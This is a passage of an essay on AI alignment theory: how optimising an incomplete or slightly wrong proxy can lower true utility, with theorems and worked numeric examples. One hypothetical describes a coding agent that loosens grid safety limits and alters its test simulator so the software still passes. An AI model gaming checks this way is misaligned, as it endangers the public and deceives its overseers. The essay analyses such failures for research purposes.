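Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises the effect of lowering the floor. It assumes that, for any level of true utility, the states that are within the resource limit and at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and doesn't extend infinitely in any direction. This condition ignores the floors. Roughly, it means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the resource limit or falls below any given level of true utility.

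The world of happiness and beauty meets this condition. The budget keeps happiness below about 4.32 however little beauty there is. If beauty had no lower limit, it could keep falling, and true utility would eventually drop below any number.

Neth gives an example that doesn't satisfy the condition. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the planner gives up allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Driving x to its floor therefore maximises true utility, and a lower floor makes that maximum higher.

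The theorem is that compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can do arbitrarily large harm when the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. More exactly, for any level of true utility, any such proxy and any feature it omits, there is a floor for that feature low enough that optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility to that level or lower and keeps it there.

The proof that compactness leads to this result extends the earlier argument. Take a level of true utility, such as −100. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states with a true utility of at least −100, one has the highest proxy utility. If the floor allows the unmentioned feature to be lowered slightly from there, a mentioned feature can be raised in exchange. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy utility than any feasible state in that group, so its true utility must be below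 −100. The same is true of every feasible state with a proxy utility that high, and the robot visits only such states once it is close enough to the proxy's maximum.

Compactness is fairly natural if returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if each feature adds to utility and cost independently of the others, each extra unit of a feature adds at least a fixed amount to the cost, and the utility an extra unit adds, relative to its cost, shrinks towards zero as the feature grows. Flo, who summarised the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, adds the condition that the floors are sufficiently low and concludes that using the AI system is then worse than not using it.

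The theorem applies to every omitted feature, even one that people hardly care about, but the less a feature matters, the lower its floor has to be before its loss outweighs the gains elsewhere. Suppose beauty counts for a hundredth as much as happiness. A planner who starts at (3, 3) and ignores beauty then does harm only if the floor for beauty is below about −129.

The theorem doesn't show that real floors are low enough. Some features have obvious floors, since there can't be fewer than zero people or butterfly species. But others can get much worse than they are today, such as the amount of pain in the world.

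### Neth's objections and his replacements

Neth thinks compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition to explain when proxies do harm. It is too weak because it still holds when the world of happiness and beauty starts at (2, 2) with a floor of zero, and in that case the planner makes things better.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than zero, then every affordable state is worth at least zero, and without floors on the features the set of these states is unbounded and so not compact. Neth's example rescales true utility to between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which keeps all the states in the same order. The planner still moves the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, with utility falling from 0.998 to 0.986, but compactness no longer holds. Neth adds that unbounded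 utilities cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

This is a good reason not to define proxy failure by compactness. It is less of a problem for the theorem itself, which concerns arbitrarily large losses. These are impossible if utility has a lower limit, so the theorem correctly excludes that case. But someone deciding whether to switch on an optimiser would want to know about limited losses too.

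Neth proposes two other conditions. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, is that in any feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its floor. At the proxy's maximum, all the omitted features are at their floors, so true utility can't be highest there. He compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where a fair settlement wouldn't leave all the absent parties with nothing.

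Minimal Balance is easy to accept, but it shows only that the planner falls short of the ideal. In the example with a floor of zero, it holds from both starting points. The planner ends up 2.40 below the best feasible state, a shortfall Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. This is the most utility worth giving up to learn the true utility function and maximise it instead. The actual proxy loss, measured from the status quo, is 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3) and −0.25 if it starts at (2, 2).

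His stronger condition, Actual Balance, requires that some unmentioned feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with this feature at its floor is worse than today's. The proxy's maximum is one of those states, so it must be worse than the present. The condition holds at (3, 3), where the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25 and the present is worth 6, but it fails at (2, 2). Converting utility to a scale between 0 and 1 makes no difference, because the condition depends only on which states are better than others.

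Neth describes Actual Balance as the idea that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and he links it to Chesterton's fence. The condition requires more than balance in the ordinary sense. The world at (2, 2) is as evenly balanced as the one at (3, 3), but it fails because it is poor. A world meets the condition if it is better now than it could be with all its resources in use and none of the omitted feature. The more resources a world currently wastes, the more it could gain from optimisation, even if the optimiser is careless.

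Actual Balance is also stricter than the argument requires. It would be enough to compare the present with states where *all* the unmentioned features are at their floors. Suppose the recommendation site has a true utility of 16. If only well-being or only diversity were at zero, the other three features could each reach 5.77, for a total of 17.32, so the site fails Actual Balance. But optimising the proxy would still make the site worse, because it drives both well-being and diversity to zero, which leaves a total of at most 14.14.

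Including every feature in the goal wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider proxies that rise with every feature people care about but weigh the features wrongly against each other. They prove that when the feasible set is bounded, optimising some proxy of this kind brings true utility down to a given level or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state with true utility that low. The frontier is the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls.

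In the world of happiness and beauty, a planner who counts happiness 20 times as much as beauty ends at (4.25, 0), as does one who ignores beauty. But when the floor is zero, every state on the frontier is worth at least 4.25, so no proxy of this kind can harm a world that starts at (2, 2) if the planner fully maximises it. Cross and colleagues stress that they show only that the bad proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to end up with one.

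### Does the real world satisfy Actual Balance?

Neth defends Actual Balance with arguments and examples, not data. In one example, a university department maximises its number of publications and ignores their significance. Research improves at first, but later the department's members flood the journals with variations on the same paper. Neth finds it plausible that if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it.

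Whether pursuing an incomplete goal leaves the world as a whole worse than it is now depends on what the goal leaves out. If it leaves out human survival, the worst case is a world with no people, which most people would rank below today's world whatever else it contained. If it leaves out only butterflies, the answer is much less clear, because a world with neither butterflies nor malaria might well be better than ours. The more features a goal omits, the more likely it is that losing one of them would outweigh any gains elsewhere.

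The answer seems to depend mainly on whether enough of one good thing can make up for having none of another. If true utility is x + y, it always can. If new technology raises the budget from 20 to 70, a planner who maximises happiness and lets beauty fall to zero reaches a utility of log₂ 69, or about 6.11, which is better than the world's original 6 at (3, 3). Any budget above 65 also leaves the world better off. But if true utility is x times y, a world without beauty has zero utility, however much happiness it contains. Actual Balance then holds for any budget, provided the world starts with some of both.

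This matters because a powerful optimiser would probably find ways to enlarge the budget. The larger the budget, the more the case for Actual Balance depends on things that have no substitute. Human life is a strong candidate, at least to people alive now, but it is harder to argue that every species, language or tradition a goal might omit is irreplaceable.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that optimising an imperfect proxy in a complex system creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, and that this happens in government, markets, evolution and AI. This historical evidence supports the idea that proxies stop tracking what people want, but it doesn't show that people end up worse off than before they adopted the proxy.

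Pursuing economic growth mostly hasn't left the world worse, even though GDP is an incomplete goal. GDP leaves out health, yet people in countries that pursued growth have generally become healthier. In the model's terms, the budget grew, and healthy workers were useful for producing more. The example is good evidence that using a proxy isn't always harmful, but weak evidence about what maximising one would do, because no government has maximised GDP alone.

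Neth also considers whether other forces might keep the features the goal omits above their minimum values. An optimiser may not control everything, and other people may defend what it neglects. He accepts that incomplete control could prevent the failure but thinks it unwise to count on this.

Another NeurIPS referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers, combined into a single value, can represent human preferences at all. This doubt applies less to Actual Balance than to compactness, because Actual Balance only requires people to judge that today's world is better than any in which some important thing is gone. They don't have to say how much better one state is than another, or rank every pair of states.

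### When the harm arrives

All of these results concern where the optimiser ends up, and none shows how quickly it gets there. Neth acknowledges the worry behind Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but replies that it would be foolish to hope to be dead before proxies fail.

In his example, the harm can come very late. If the world starts at (3, 3) with a floor of zero and the planner uses the spare budget first, true utility doesn't fall below its starting level until the planner has made 80% of the possible gain in happiness. If the world starts at (2, 2) with a floor of −3, the figure is nearly 98%. After that, gaining the last 0.05 of happiness lowers beauty by about 2.7 units.

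An optimiser doesn't have to take this route, though. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also allows a robot to immediately and sharply reduce a feature its goal omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, so that true utility falls from the start. Actual Balance is compatible with both patterns. Some of the remedies in the two papers, such as stopping early or revising the proxy along the way, work only if people notice the decline in time, and they may not be able to measure the features that are declining.

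## Is the present better than what a wrong goal would produce?

Neth's condition of Actual Balance holds only if the world is already fairly good, and there is a simple symmetry argument that a wrong goal needn't do harm on average. Suppose an agent maximises X, and Y is a quantity unrelated to X. If maximising X tended to lower Y, it would tend to raise −Y. But −Y is also unrelated to X, so there's no more reason to expect Y to fall than −Y. Maximising X should therefore raise Y about as often as it lowers it.

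For some quantities this is clearly right. Let Y be the number of pebbles whose longest side points north, minus the number whose longest side points east. An agent that turns the planet into paperclips would change Y, but nobody could predict whether it would rise or fall.

The usual reply is that people try to keep children fed, houses dry and rivers clean, whereas nobody tries to keep pebbles pointing north. When people work to keep a quantity high, it's probably higher than it would be in a world arranged without regard to it. If so, a large disturbance will lower it more often than raise it.

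Suppose the present is better, by true utility, than 95% of the states a powerful agent could reach, and the agent's goal leads it to one of those states without regard to true utility. The new state then has a 95% chance of being worse. If the present were better than only half of those states, the chance would be 50%, as the symmetry argument claims. So the dispute is about how the present ranks among the states the agent could reach.

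The present can rank high among possible arrangements of the world without being good. People need oxygen and a narrow range of temperatures to survive, and most ways of rearranging the planet's matter would provide neither. Someone who thinks the world is poor, unjust and badly governed could still prefer it to almost all of those arrangements. The reply is therefore much stronger for human survival than for, say, the quality of public transport.

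### What an agent could conclude from Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong asks what an agent should do if this law is all it knows about the flaws in its goal. Let V be the proxy, U the true utility, and W = U − V the error. The agent knows V but not W. If it considers each possible W as likely as −W, the errors average to zero and every plan's expected true utility equals its proxy score. The agent therefore maximises the proxy as if it were the true utility.

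Armstrong argues that people who appeal to Goodhart's law know more than this. In his example, a factory is supposed to make nails, and the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent takes control of the world's metal production, which raises the count but makes the number of nails collapse. Here W is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. With the opposite error, true utility would be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, and the agent would increase it enormously. Both errors are logically possible, but hardly anyone would want the second kind of factory.

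He turns this into a condition. Let π₀ be a default policy, such as leaving things alone, and let π_V be the policy that maximises the proxy. If maximising the proxy does worse than the default, then

W(π₀) − W(π_V) > V(π_V) − V(π₀)

where every term is an expected value. In words, the error favours the default by more than the proxy favours its own maximum. The right-hand side can't be negative, so if W meets the condition, −W doesn't, and the errors no longer cancel. The agent should now maximise V plus the average of all the errors that meet the condition. The more powerful the agent is, the higher it can push V and the stricter the condition becomes.

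One reader objected that the agent would find another plan with a very high proxy score, whose error is independent of π_V's. An example supports this. Suppose the default has a proxy score of 0, π_V scores 20 and a very different plan scores 19, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 10. When the agent learns that the default is better than π_V, the default's expected true utility rises from 0 to about 13.2, and π_V's falls from 20 to about 6.8. The third plan's stays at 19, so the agent chooses that plan.

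The reader suggested assuming instead that the default beats every plan that does too well on the proxy, but wondered whether this was just a complicated way of telling the agent to settle for a good enough score. Armstrong says his condition can't identify a good goal without other information.

The readers also disagreed about why wrong goals do harm. One thought it was because people have an unusual amount of power and live in an unusually orderly world, so they have a lot to lose. Another thought that how good the present is hardly mattered, and imagined someone who values only seeing red, in a universe where red is hard to find. The present is already bad by this person's standards, but an agent built to provide red could still be a disaster. If its goal were slightly wrong, it might show red to itself and stop the person from seeing any.

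Both readers can be right, because the first measures loss from today and the second measures it from the best feasible state, much as Neth's ideal proxy loss does. An agent that took over every laboratory might leave the number of cancer deaths unchanged and still prevent a cure. The symmetry argument concerns only losses measured from today, so even if it were correct, people could lose a great deal to an agent with a wrong goal.

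### Fisher's model of random changes

In a model of evolution published in 1930, Ronald Fisher showed that larger random changes are more likely to do harm. He compared an organism to a microscope with many knobs. If the image is nearly sharp, turning all the knobs slightly at random has almost an even chance of improving it, but turning them a long way will almost certainly blur it.

*Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* gives the formal version. An organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits. The environment has a single best point, and fitness depends only on the organism's distance d from that point. A mutation is a step of length r. To apply the model to the world, we can replace traits with features and fitness with true utility.

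A step helps if it ends closer to the best point than it started. Some geometry shows that this happens when the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the best point is greater than r/2d. If the step's direction is random and n is large, the cosine is roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The probability that the step helps is therefore about

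1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. With 100 features and d = 1, a random step helps 46% of the time if its length is 0.02, 31% of the time if it is 0.1 and 2% of the time if it is 0.4. A step longer than 2 can't help in any direction, because it always overshoots.

*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses a version of the model in which the value of a state is minus half its squared distance from the best point. A random step of length r then lowers the value by r²/2 on average, whatever the starting distance. For example, a step of 0.4 from a distance of 1 lowers the value from −0.5 to an average of −0.58.

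The symmetry argument is nearly right about very small changes but badly wrong about large ones, at least near a peak. It also becomes less accurate as the number of features grows. With 10,000 features instead of 100, a step of 0.1 helps only about 3 times in 10 million.

A random change is more likely to improve a world that is far from its best point. If d is 10 instead of 1, a random step of 0.4 in the world with 100 features helps about 42% of the time. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* found a similar pattern in viruses by comparing selection coefficients, which measure how much a mutation improves an organism's reproduction. The largest was 0.288 among viruses exposed to the drug oseltamivir and 0.117 among those that were not. The average for beneficial mutations was also higher with the drug, at 0.026 compared with 0.016. The paper takes this as a sign that the drug left the viruses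 further from their optimum. By the same reasoning, people whose institutions suit them badly have more to gain from a random upheaval.

The model also assumes a single peak, as *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* points out. If several very different arrangements of the world are good, a large step could land near another one. Also, an agent with a goal doesn't move at random. If its goal points partly towards the peak, with a cosine of 0.3, then from d = 1 any step shorter than 0.6 helps and any longer step does harm.

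We can't learn from the model whether the human world is anywhere near a peak. Viruses get close to their peaks through natural selection. The nearest equivalent for the human world is the work people have done to make it suit them.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

If people have shaped the world to suit themselves, its present state is evidence of what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm around this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is intact. Most careless ways of crossing the room would have broken it, so the robot can infer that she wants to keep it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the same idea with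 a carpet beside a paved path. If nobody has ever stepped on the carpet, people have probably been avoiding it, so the robot should avoid it too.

The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It assumes that the value of a state is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ. It also assumes that Alice nearly always picks the best action when much is at stake and acts almost at random when little is. For any θ, the probability of the state s₀ that the robot observes is the sum over all the pasts that could have led to it:

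p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

RLSP searches for weights that make the observed state likely, while accounting for how plausible the weights were beforehand. The robot then maximises a reward that combines these weights with its instructions.

Shah and colleagues compared a robot using RLSP with three simpler ones in small simulated worlds. The first only follows its instructions. The second also avoids changing any feature of the world, and the third avoids making any state harder to reach than it would be if the robot did nothing.

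| Task | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door without breaking a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Reach the door without breaking a vase or a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being told to | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when told to | succeeds | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds |
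| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when not told to | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice had no reason to go near | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot with a penalty for change breaks the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP infers that Alice wants apples because a basket that used to be empty now holds two. It fails the last task because no sensible route of Alice's would have passed the vase, so the intact vase is no evidence of her wishes. Without Alice's starting position, the algorithm considered more routes, including some that passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

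These are toy worlds in which the algorithm knows the laws of motion and has a list of features that people wrote by hand. Its conclusions also depend on how long it thinks Alice has been at work. If it overestimates that time, the unbroken vase becomes even stronger evidence that she cares about vases. But if it believes she has had 100 steps to pick apples and has picked only two, it concludes that she doesn't much want them.

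None of this shows that the present is good. RLSP assumes that Alice has been pursuing her preferences successfully, so the present state will very probably have the highest value under the weights it infers. It would reach much the same conclusion about a traffic jam as about a well-kept garden. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody has found a simple way to separate people's preferences from their mistakes. The drivers in the jam might enjoy queuing, or they might all want to get home and be blocking one another.

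The present also contains many good things that nobody brought about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of what people do, so their algorithm wouldn't infer that people want it. This is a limitation of the algorithm, but the example supports the reply to the symmetry argument. People evolved to depend on the air and temperatures they found on Earth, so these suit them even though no one has been maintaining them.

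### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that the present has this kind of advantage and ask how much information a goal needs to preserve it. In their model, an agent chooses a policy, the environment turns the policy into an outcome, and the outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how the environment works, but it maximises a proxy reward set by a designer.

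The contemporary value is the best average true reward achievable by a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. Since the rest of the world stays the same, the contemporary value can be thought of as the value of the world before anyone has put an AI to work.

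The primordial value is the best average true reward that results when a capable agent maximises a *goal* chosen with the same lack of knowledge. Suppose the robot is now superintelligent and its goal is to make its cameras deliver whatever images an untrained network scores highest. It might rearrange the whole world to get them. In the cases Marklund and colleagues have in mind, the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. They call a result catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

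A more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it does nothing, people keep running the grid as before. If it proposes random changes to the code, the programmers will reject nearly all of them. But suppose the agent is very capable, and its proxy is a score that rises when there are fewer power cuts and when the software passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

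The designer could rule out this trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand. The paper's main theorem quantifies how much the designer would have to specify. The theorem uses the attainability of an outcome, which is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. An outcome here is an entire history. For the grid, it includes every future sensor reading and log entry, so any particular outcome is possible in very few environments.

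A toy case shows how attainability affects the calculation. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, independently of the others. Suppose the attainability is one in a million. This is like giving each outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, where only the outcomes with one particular label will turn out to be possible. The designer has to set the goal before anyone knows which label that is, and the agent will then choose the possible outcome with the highest proxy reward. The designer therefore has to make sure that the top outcome is safe for a large enough share of the million labels, and information about one label doesn't help with the others.

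For the general model, the theorem states that a goal that reaches the threshold must satisfy

I ≥ (1/a) · [t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

Here I is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward, and a fixed-length message from the designer to the agent must be at least that long. The threshold is t, and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The primordial term, b, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that an arbitrary goal produces. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b.

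If the threshold is 0.5 and the primordial term is 0.01, the bracket is 0.5·log₂ 50 + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.99), which is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the goal must contain about 2.3 million bits. That's roughly 0.3 megabytes, the size of a small digital photograph, and a designer could probably supply it. If the attainability is one in a trillion, the goal must contain about 2.3 trillion bits, or nearly 300 gigabytes. In that case, a goal with only 2.3 million bits couldn't achieve an average reward above about 0.0102, which is hardly better than an arbitrary goal.

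The force of the theorem therefore depends mostly on attainability, which nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer of the coding agent might have to list millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes to specify. But *I* is a lower bound on information, and terabytes per outcome seems far more than the formula requires. Although a *particular* history may take a terabyte to describe, the designer only has to pick out *some* safe history. If one history in a hundred is safe, this takes fewer than seven bits. It takes a terabyte only if about one history in 2 to the power of 8 trillion is safe.

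### What the theorem takes for granted

The model assumes that the present is better than what a wrong goal would produce. In the toy case, this means that a policy picked at random is more likely to be safe than an outcome picked at random. Suppose 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, but only 1% of outcomes are safe. An agent that picks a policy at random then gets an average reward of 0.9, while a capable agent with an arbitrary goal averages 0.01. If only 1% of policies led to safe outcomes, the present would have no advantage and there would be no threshold to fall below. Marklund and colleagues support the assumption with the examples of the robot and the energy grid, but don't try to prove it.

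In their model, the advantage comes from the fact that the results of acting blindly carry information about what the designer wants, unlike the range of results an agent *could* produce. This is close to the reply to the symmetry argument. People have arranged their surroundings so that clumsy or ignorant actions mostly turn out all right, by putting handrails on stairs and having programmers review one another's code. An agent powerful enough to get around these arrangements loses their protection.

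The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is harder to accept, because people routinely apply a judgement about one case to many similar ones. Gallow's neutral measure has the same weakness.

A second theorem partly deals with this problem by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable group, which is the chance that a capable agent can bring about some outcome in it. If the agent can reach even one group with an average probability of 90%, the bound in the example drops from millions of bits to about 2.6.

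Marklund and colleagues reply that generalisation probably won't help this much. If the environment is deterministic and all the histories in a group are equally attainable, then the whole group is no more attainable than any single history in it. Equal attainability here means that if one history in a group is impossible, all the others are too. That might be roughly true of small groups of nearly identical histories. It seems wrong for a broad group such as "the lights stay on", because an agent that can't keep them on in one way can often do it in another. How much generalisation helps therefore depends heavily on whether human preferences divide the future into a few broad groups or a vast number of narrow ones. The paper leaves more realistic forms of generalisation to later work.

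The theorem also assumes that the designer writes no facts about the environment into the goal beyond what the true reward already reveals. It therefore doesn't cover a designer who looks at the world and tells the agent to keep most of it as it is, or Shah's robot, which learns from an unbroken vase. The result applies only to a goal that the designer fixes in advance and never revises. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do better by updating its goal as it gets feedback, asks the designer about outcomes it is unsure of, or learns from its surroundings.

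The paper uses "catastrophic" in a technical sense. With a threshold of 0.5 and rewards of 0 or 1, a goal counts as catastrophic even if it leads to a safe outcome 49% of the time. So a goal that carries too little information will miss the threshold on average, but it won't necessarily lead to disaster.

### When a little optimisation beats doing nothing

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. It starts from P₀, an even mixture of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The agent may depart from this mixture to raise its proxy reward, but it pays a penalty equal to the KL divergence from P₀. It ends up choosing policy π with a probability proportional to

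P₀(π) · e^(λ·f(π))

where f(π) is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure. If λ is zero, the agent keeps to the original mixture and gets the contemporary value. If λ is very large, it nearly always chooses the policy in the mixture with the highest proxy reward.

The theorem is that, however few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which the agent does better on average than the contemporary value. The only requirement is that some policies in the mixture may be better than others. The proof uses a proxy that adds a lot of random noise to a faint copy of the true reward. When λ is just above zero, the noise cancels out on average and the faint copy shifts the agent slightly towards better policies.

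A made-up example shows how limited optimisation can help and further optimisation can destroy the gain. Suppose there are a million ordinary policies. Half have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1, and the other half have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. There is also a single trick with a true value of 0 and a proxy reward of 10. With no optimisation, the average true value is 0.5. When λ is 1, it rises to 0.54, because the agent favours the better half and chooses the trick only about 1% of the time. When λ is 1.5, the agent chooses the trick more than half the time, and the average falls to 0.26. When λ is 2, the average is about 0.005.

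In this example, doubling the pressure turns a modest gain into an almost total loss. The theorem guarantees that a gain exists for a suitable proxy, but it doesn't give the size of the gain or a way for a designer who can't measure true value to find the right λ. The gain is also relative to the contemporary value, so the theorem is reassuring only if the starting policies are harmless.

### Who the present is good for

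The reply to the symmetry argument is strongest for people who have had the most say in how the world is arranged. Someone with a comfortable house in a peaceful country has more to lose from a random upheaval than someone in a forced-labour camp, although the prisoner also needs air and food.

Farm animals are an even harder case. People kill tens of billions of them for food every year, and many spend their lives in crowded sheds. People designed these sheds to produce cheap meat, so they aren't random arrangements from a chicken's point of view. An algorithm that inferred preferences from a shed would learn the farmer's preferences. If the shed is close to the *worst* arrangement for the chicken, Fisher's formula applies in reverse, so with 100 features, a random step of 0.4 from a state at distance 1 from the worst point is an improvement 98% of the time.

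No one maintains the welfare of wild animals either. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, whether or not the animals enjoy their lives, and in many species most of the young die soon after they hatch. But wild animals are adapted to the temperatures, food and air around them, so most large changes would kill them. People disagree about whether wild animals' lives are worth living, and so about whether this would be worse for them than the present.

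People who give priority to preventing suffering might therefore rank the present below many of the worlds that a wrong goal could produce. On the extreme view that only suffering matters, an agent that turned the Earth into paperclips and left nothing alive would have produced the best possible result, since there would be no suffering. The primordial value would then be higher than the contemporary value, which would reverse Marklund's gap.

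This conclusion depends on the agent leaving an empty world. An agent might instead find it useful to create huge numbers of workers that can suffer. If today's suffering counts as −1, an empty world as 0 and a world full of suffering workers as −1,000, the wrong goal is worse than the present on average once the chance of creating those workers is above one in a thousand. Someone who gives suffering priority but also cares about whether people go on living would prefer the present at an even smaller chance.

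## How accurate must a goal be for its maximum to be acceptable?

Designers of a powerful agent would try to describe what people want rather than give it an arbitrary goal, and they would probably get much of the description right. If the value fragility thesis is correct, the maximum of such a goal may still be unacceptable.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He argues that losing a single value can be enough to make the future worthless, though this isn't true of every value, and he imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cares about feelings but not about what they refer to would feel that it had made discoveries and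 helped friends, without doing either. A mind that puts no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible.

He doesn't expect greater intelligence to correct the mistake. He thinks the human dislike of repetition is a quirk of evolution, and that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best thing they had found.

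These examples are not a proof, and Yudkowsky says the full defence would take up three quarters of his earlier posts. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a more formal argument, and the closest he has found is extremal Goodhart, the failure in which a proxy tracks true utility in ordinary states but not in extreme ones. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space than the one in which the two were correlated. If the correlation has broken down there, a very high proxy score gives no information about true utility, and the result should be about as good as a random point in that space. Yudkowsky considers a random arrangement of matter worthless. Carlsmith adds that the argument is not conclusive and its supporters need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

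### Two ways for a correlation to break down

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes two ways that a proxy which is accurate in ordinary conditions can fail at extremes. The first is that the proxy is too simple. Suppose that x bags of fertiliser add x − x²/100 sacks of grain to a harvest. A farmer who has never used more than five bags will find that each bag adds about one sack, and within that range this rule is never wrong by more than a quarter of a sack. A farmer who maximised by this rule would use as many bags as possible, but the harvest peaks at 50 bags. Using 100 bags adds nothing, and using 150 makes the harvest 75 sacks smaller than it would be with no fertiliser.

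The second way is that the relationship itself changes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Readings near the top of its scale then correspond to far more damage than you would predict from calmer days.

In both cases, more observations of ordinary states might not reveal the problem. The farmer could repeat the five-bag experiment for decades and still have little reason to doubt the rule.

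### A goal that is nearly right everywhere

There is a simple limit on how much harm a nearly correct goal can do. Let V be true utility and U the proxy, and suppose that they differ by at most ε in every feasible state. Let a be the state that maximises U and b the state that maximises V. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because U and V are never more than ε apart, and the middle step holds because a has the highest proxy score. So maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε compared with maximising true utility, however powerful the optimiser is.

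A goal's maximum is therefore sure to be at least as good as the present if 2ε is no more than the difference in true utility between the best feasible state and the present. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, the best feasible state has a true utility of 6.64. If the world starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, an ε of 0.32 is small enough. If it starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, an ε of 1.32 is small enough.

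The actual loss can be far below the limit. If a planner includes both features but gives happiness 10% too much weight, it moves the world to about 3.39 for happiness and 3.25 for beauty, where true utility is only 0.003 below its maximum. The loss is this small because a small move in any direction from a smooth peak lowers utility very little.

A small error in the goal can move the maximum a long way and still cause only a small loss. If the budget is x + y ≤ 10 and true utility is x + 1.01y, the best state puts everything into y and is worth 10.1. A planner who swaps the two weights puts everything into x. That state is as far from the best one as the budget allows, but it is still worth 10, a loss of about 1%.

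So slightly different goals can lead to very different states without either state being bad by the standards of the other goal. The loss can be large only if the proxy is badly wrong somewhere, but being wrong about a tiny fraction of states can be enough. Take the world with ten features and 10²⁰ states, with true utilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Suppose the proxy is exactly right except in one state in a billion, which it scores at 2 whatever the state's true utility. An optimiser that checks 1,000 states has about a one in a million chance of finding a wrongly scored state, and it typically ends with a true utility of about 0.999. An optimiser that checks 10 billion states will find about ten wrongly scored states and choose one of them, so it will end with a true utility of 0.5 on average, the same as if it had picked a state at random.

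This proxy could be called "slightly wrong", since its average error is less than two parts in a billion, but so could a proxy with an ε of 0.01, which loses at most 0.02. Value fragility is plausible for goals that are slightly wrong on average, but false for goals that are slightly wrong everywhere. But designers can check a goal only in states they can observe or imagine, and an agent that gains new abilities can also reach states that nobody has checked.

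### Choosing by a noisy score

Another line of work treats the error as random. Each option has a true value V and an error X, and the optimiser sees only their sum, U. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true value of an option with score t is

E[V | U = t] = t · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of the value and the error. If they are equal, half of any increase in the score is real. The best of 1,000 options then has a true value about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.2 for someone who could see true value directly. With a million options, the figure rises to about 3.4. The proxy wastes some of the effort, but more selection always helps.

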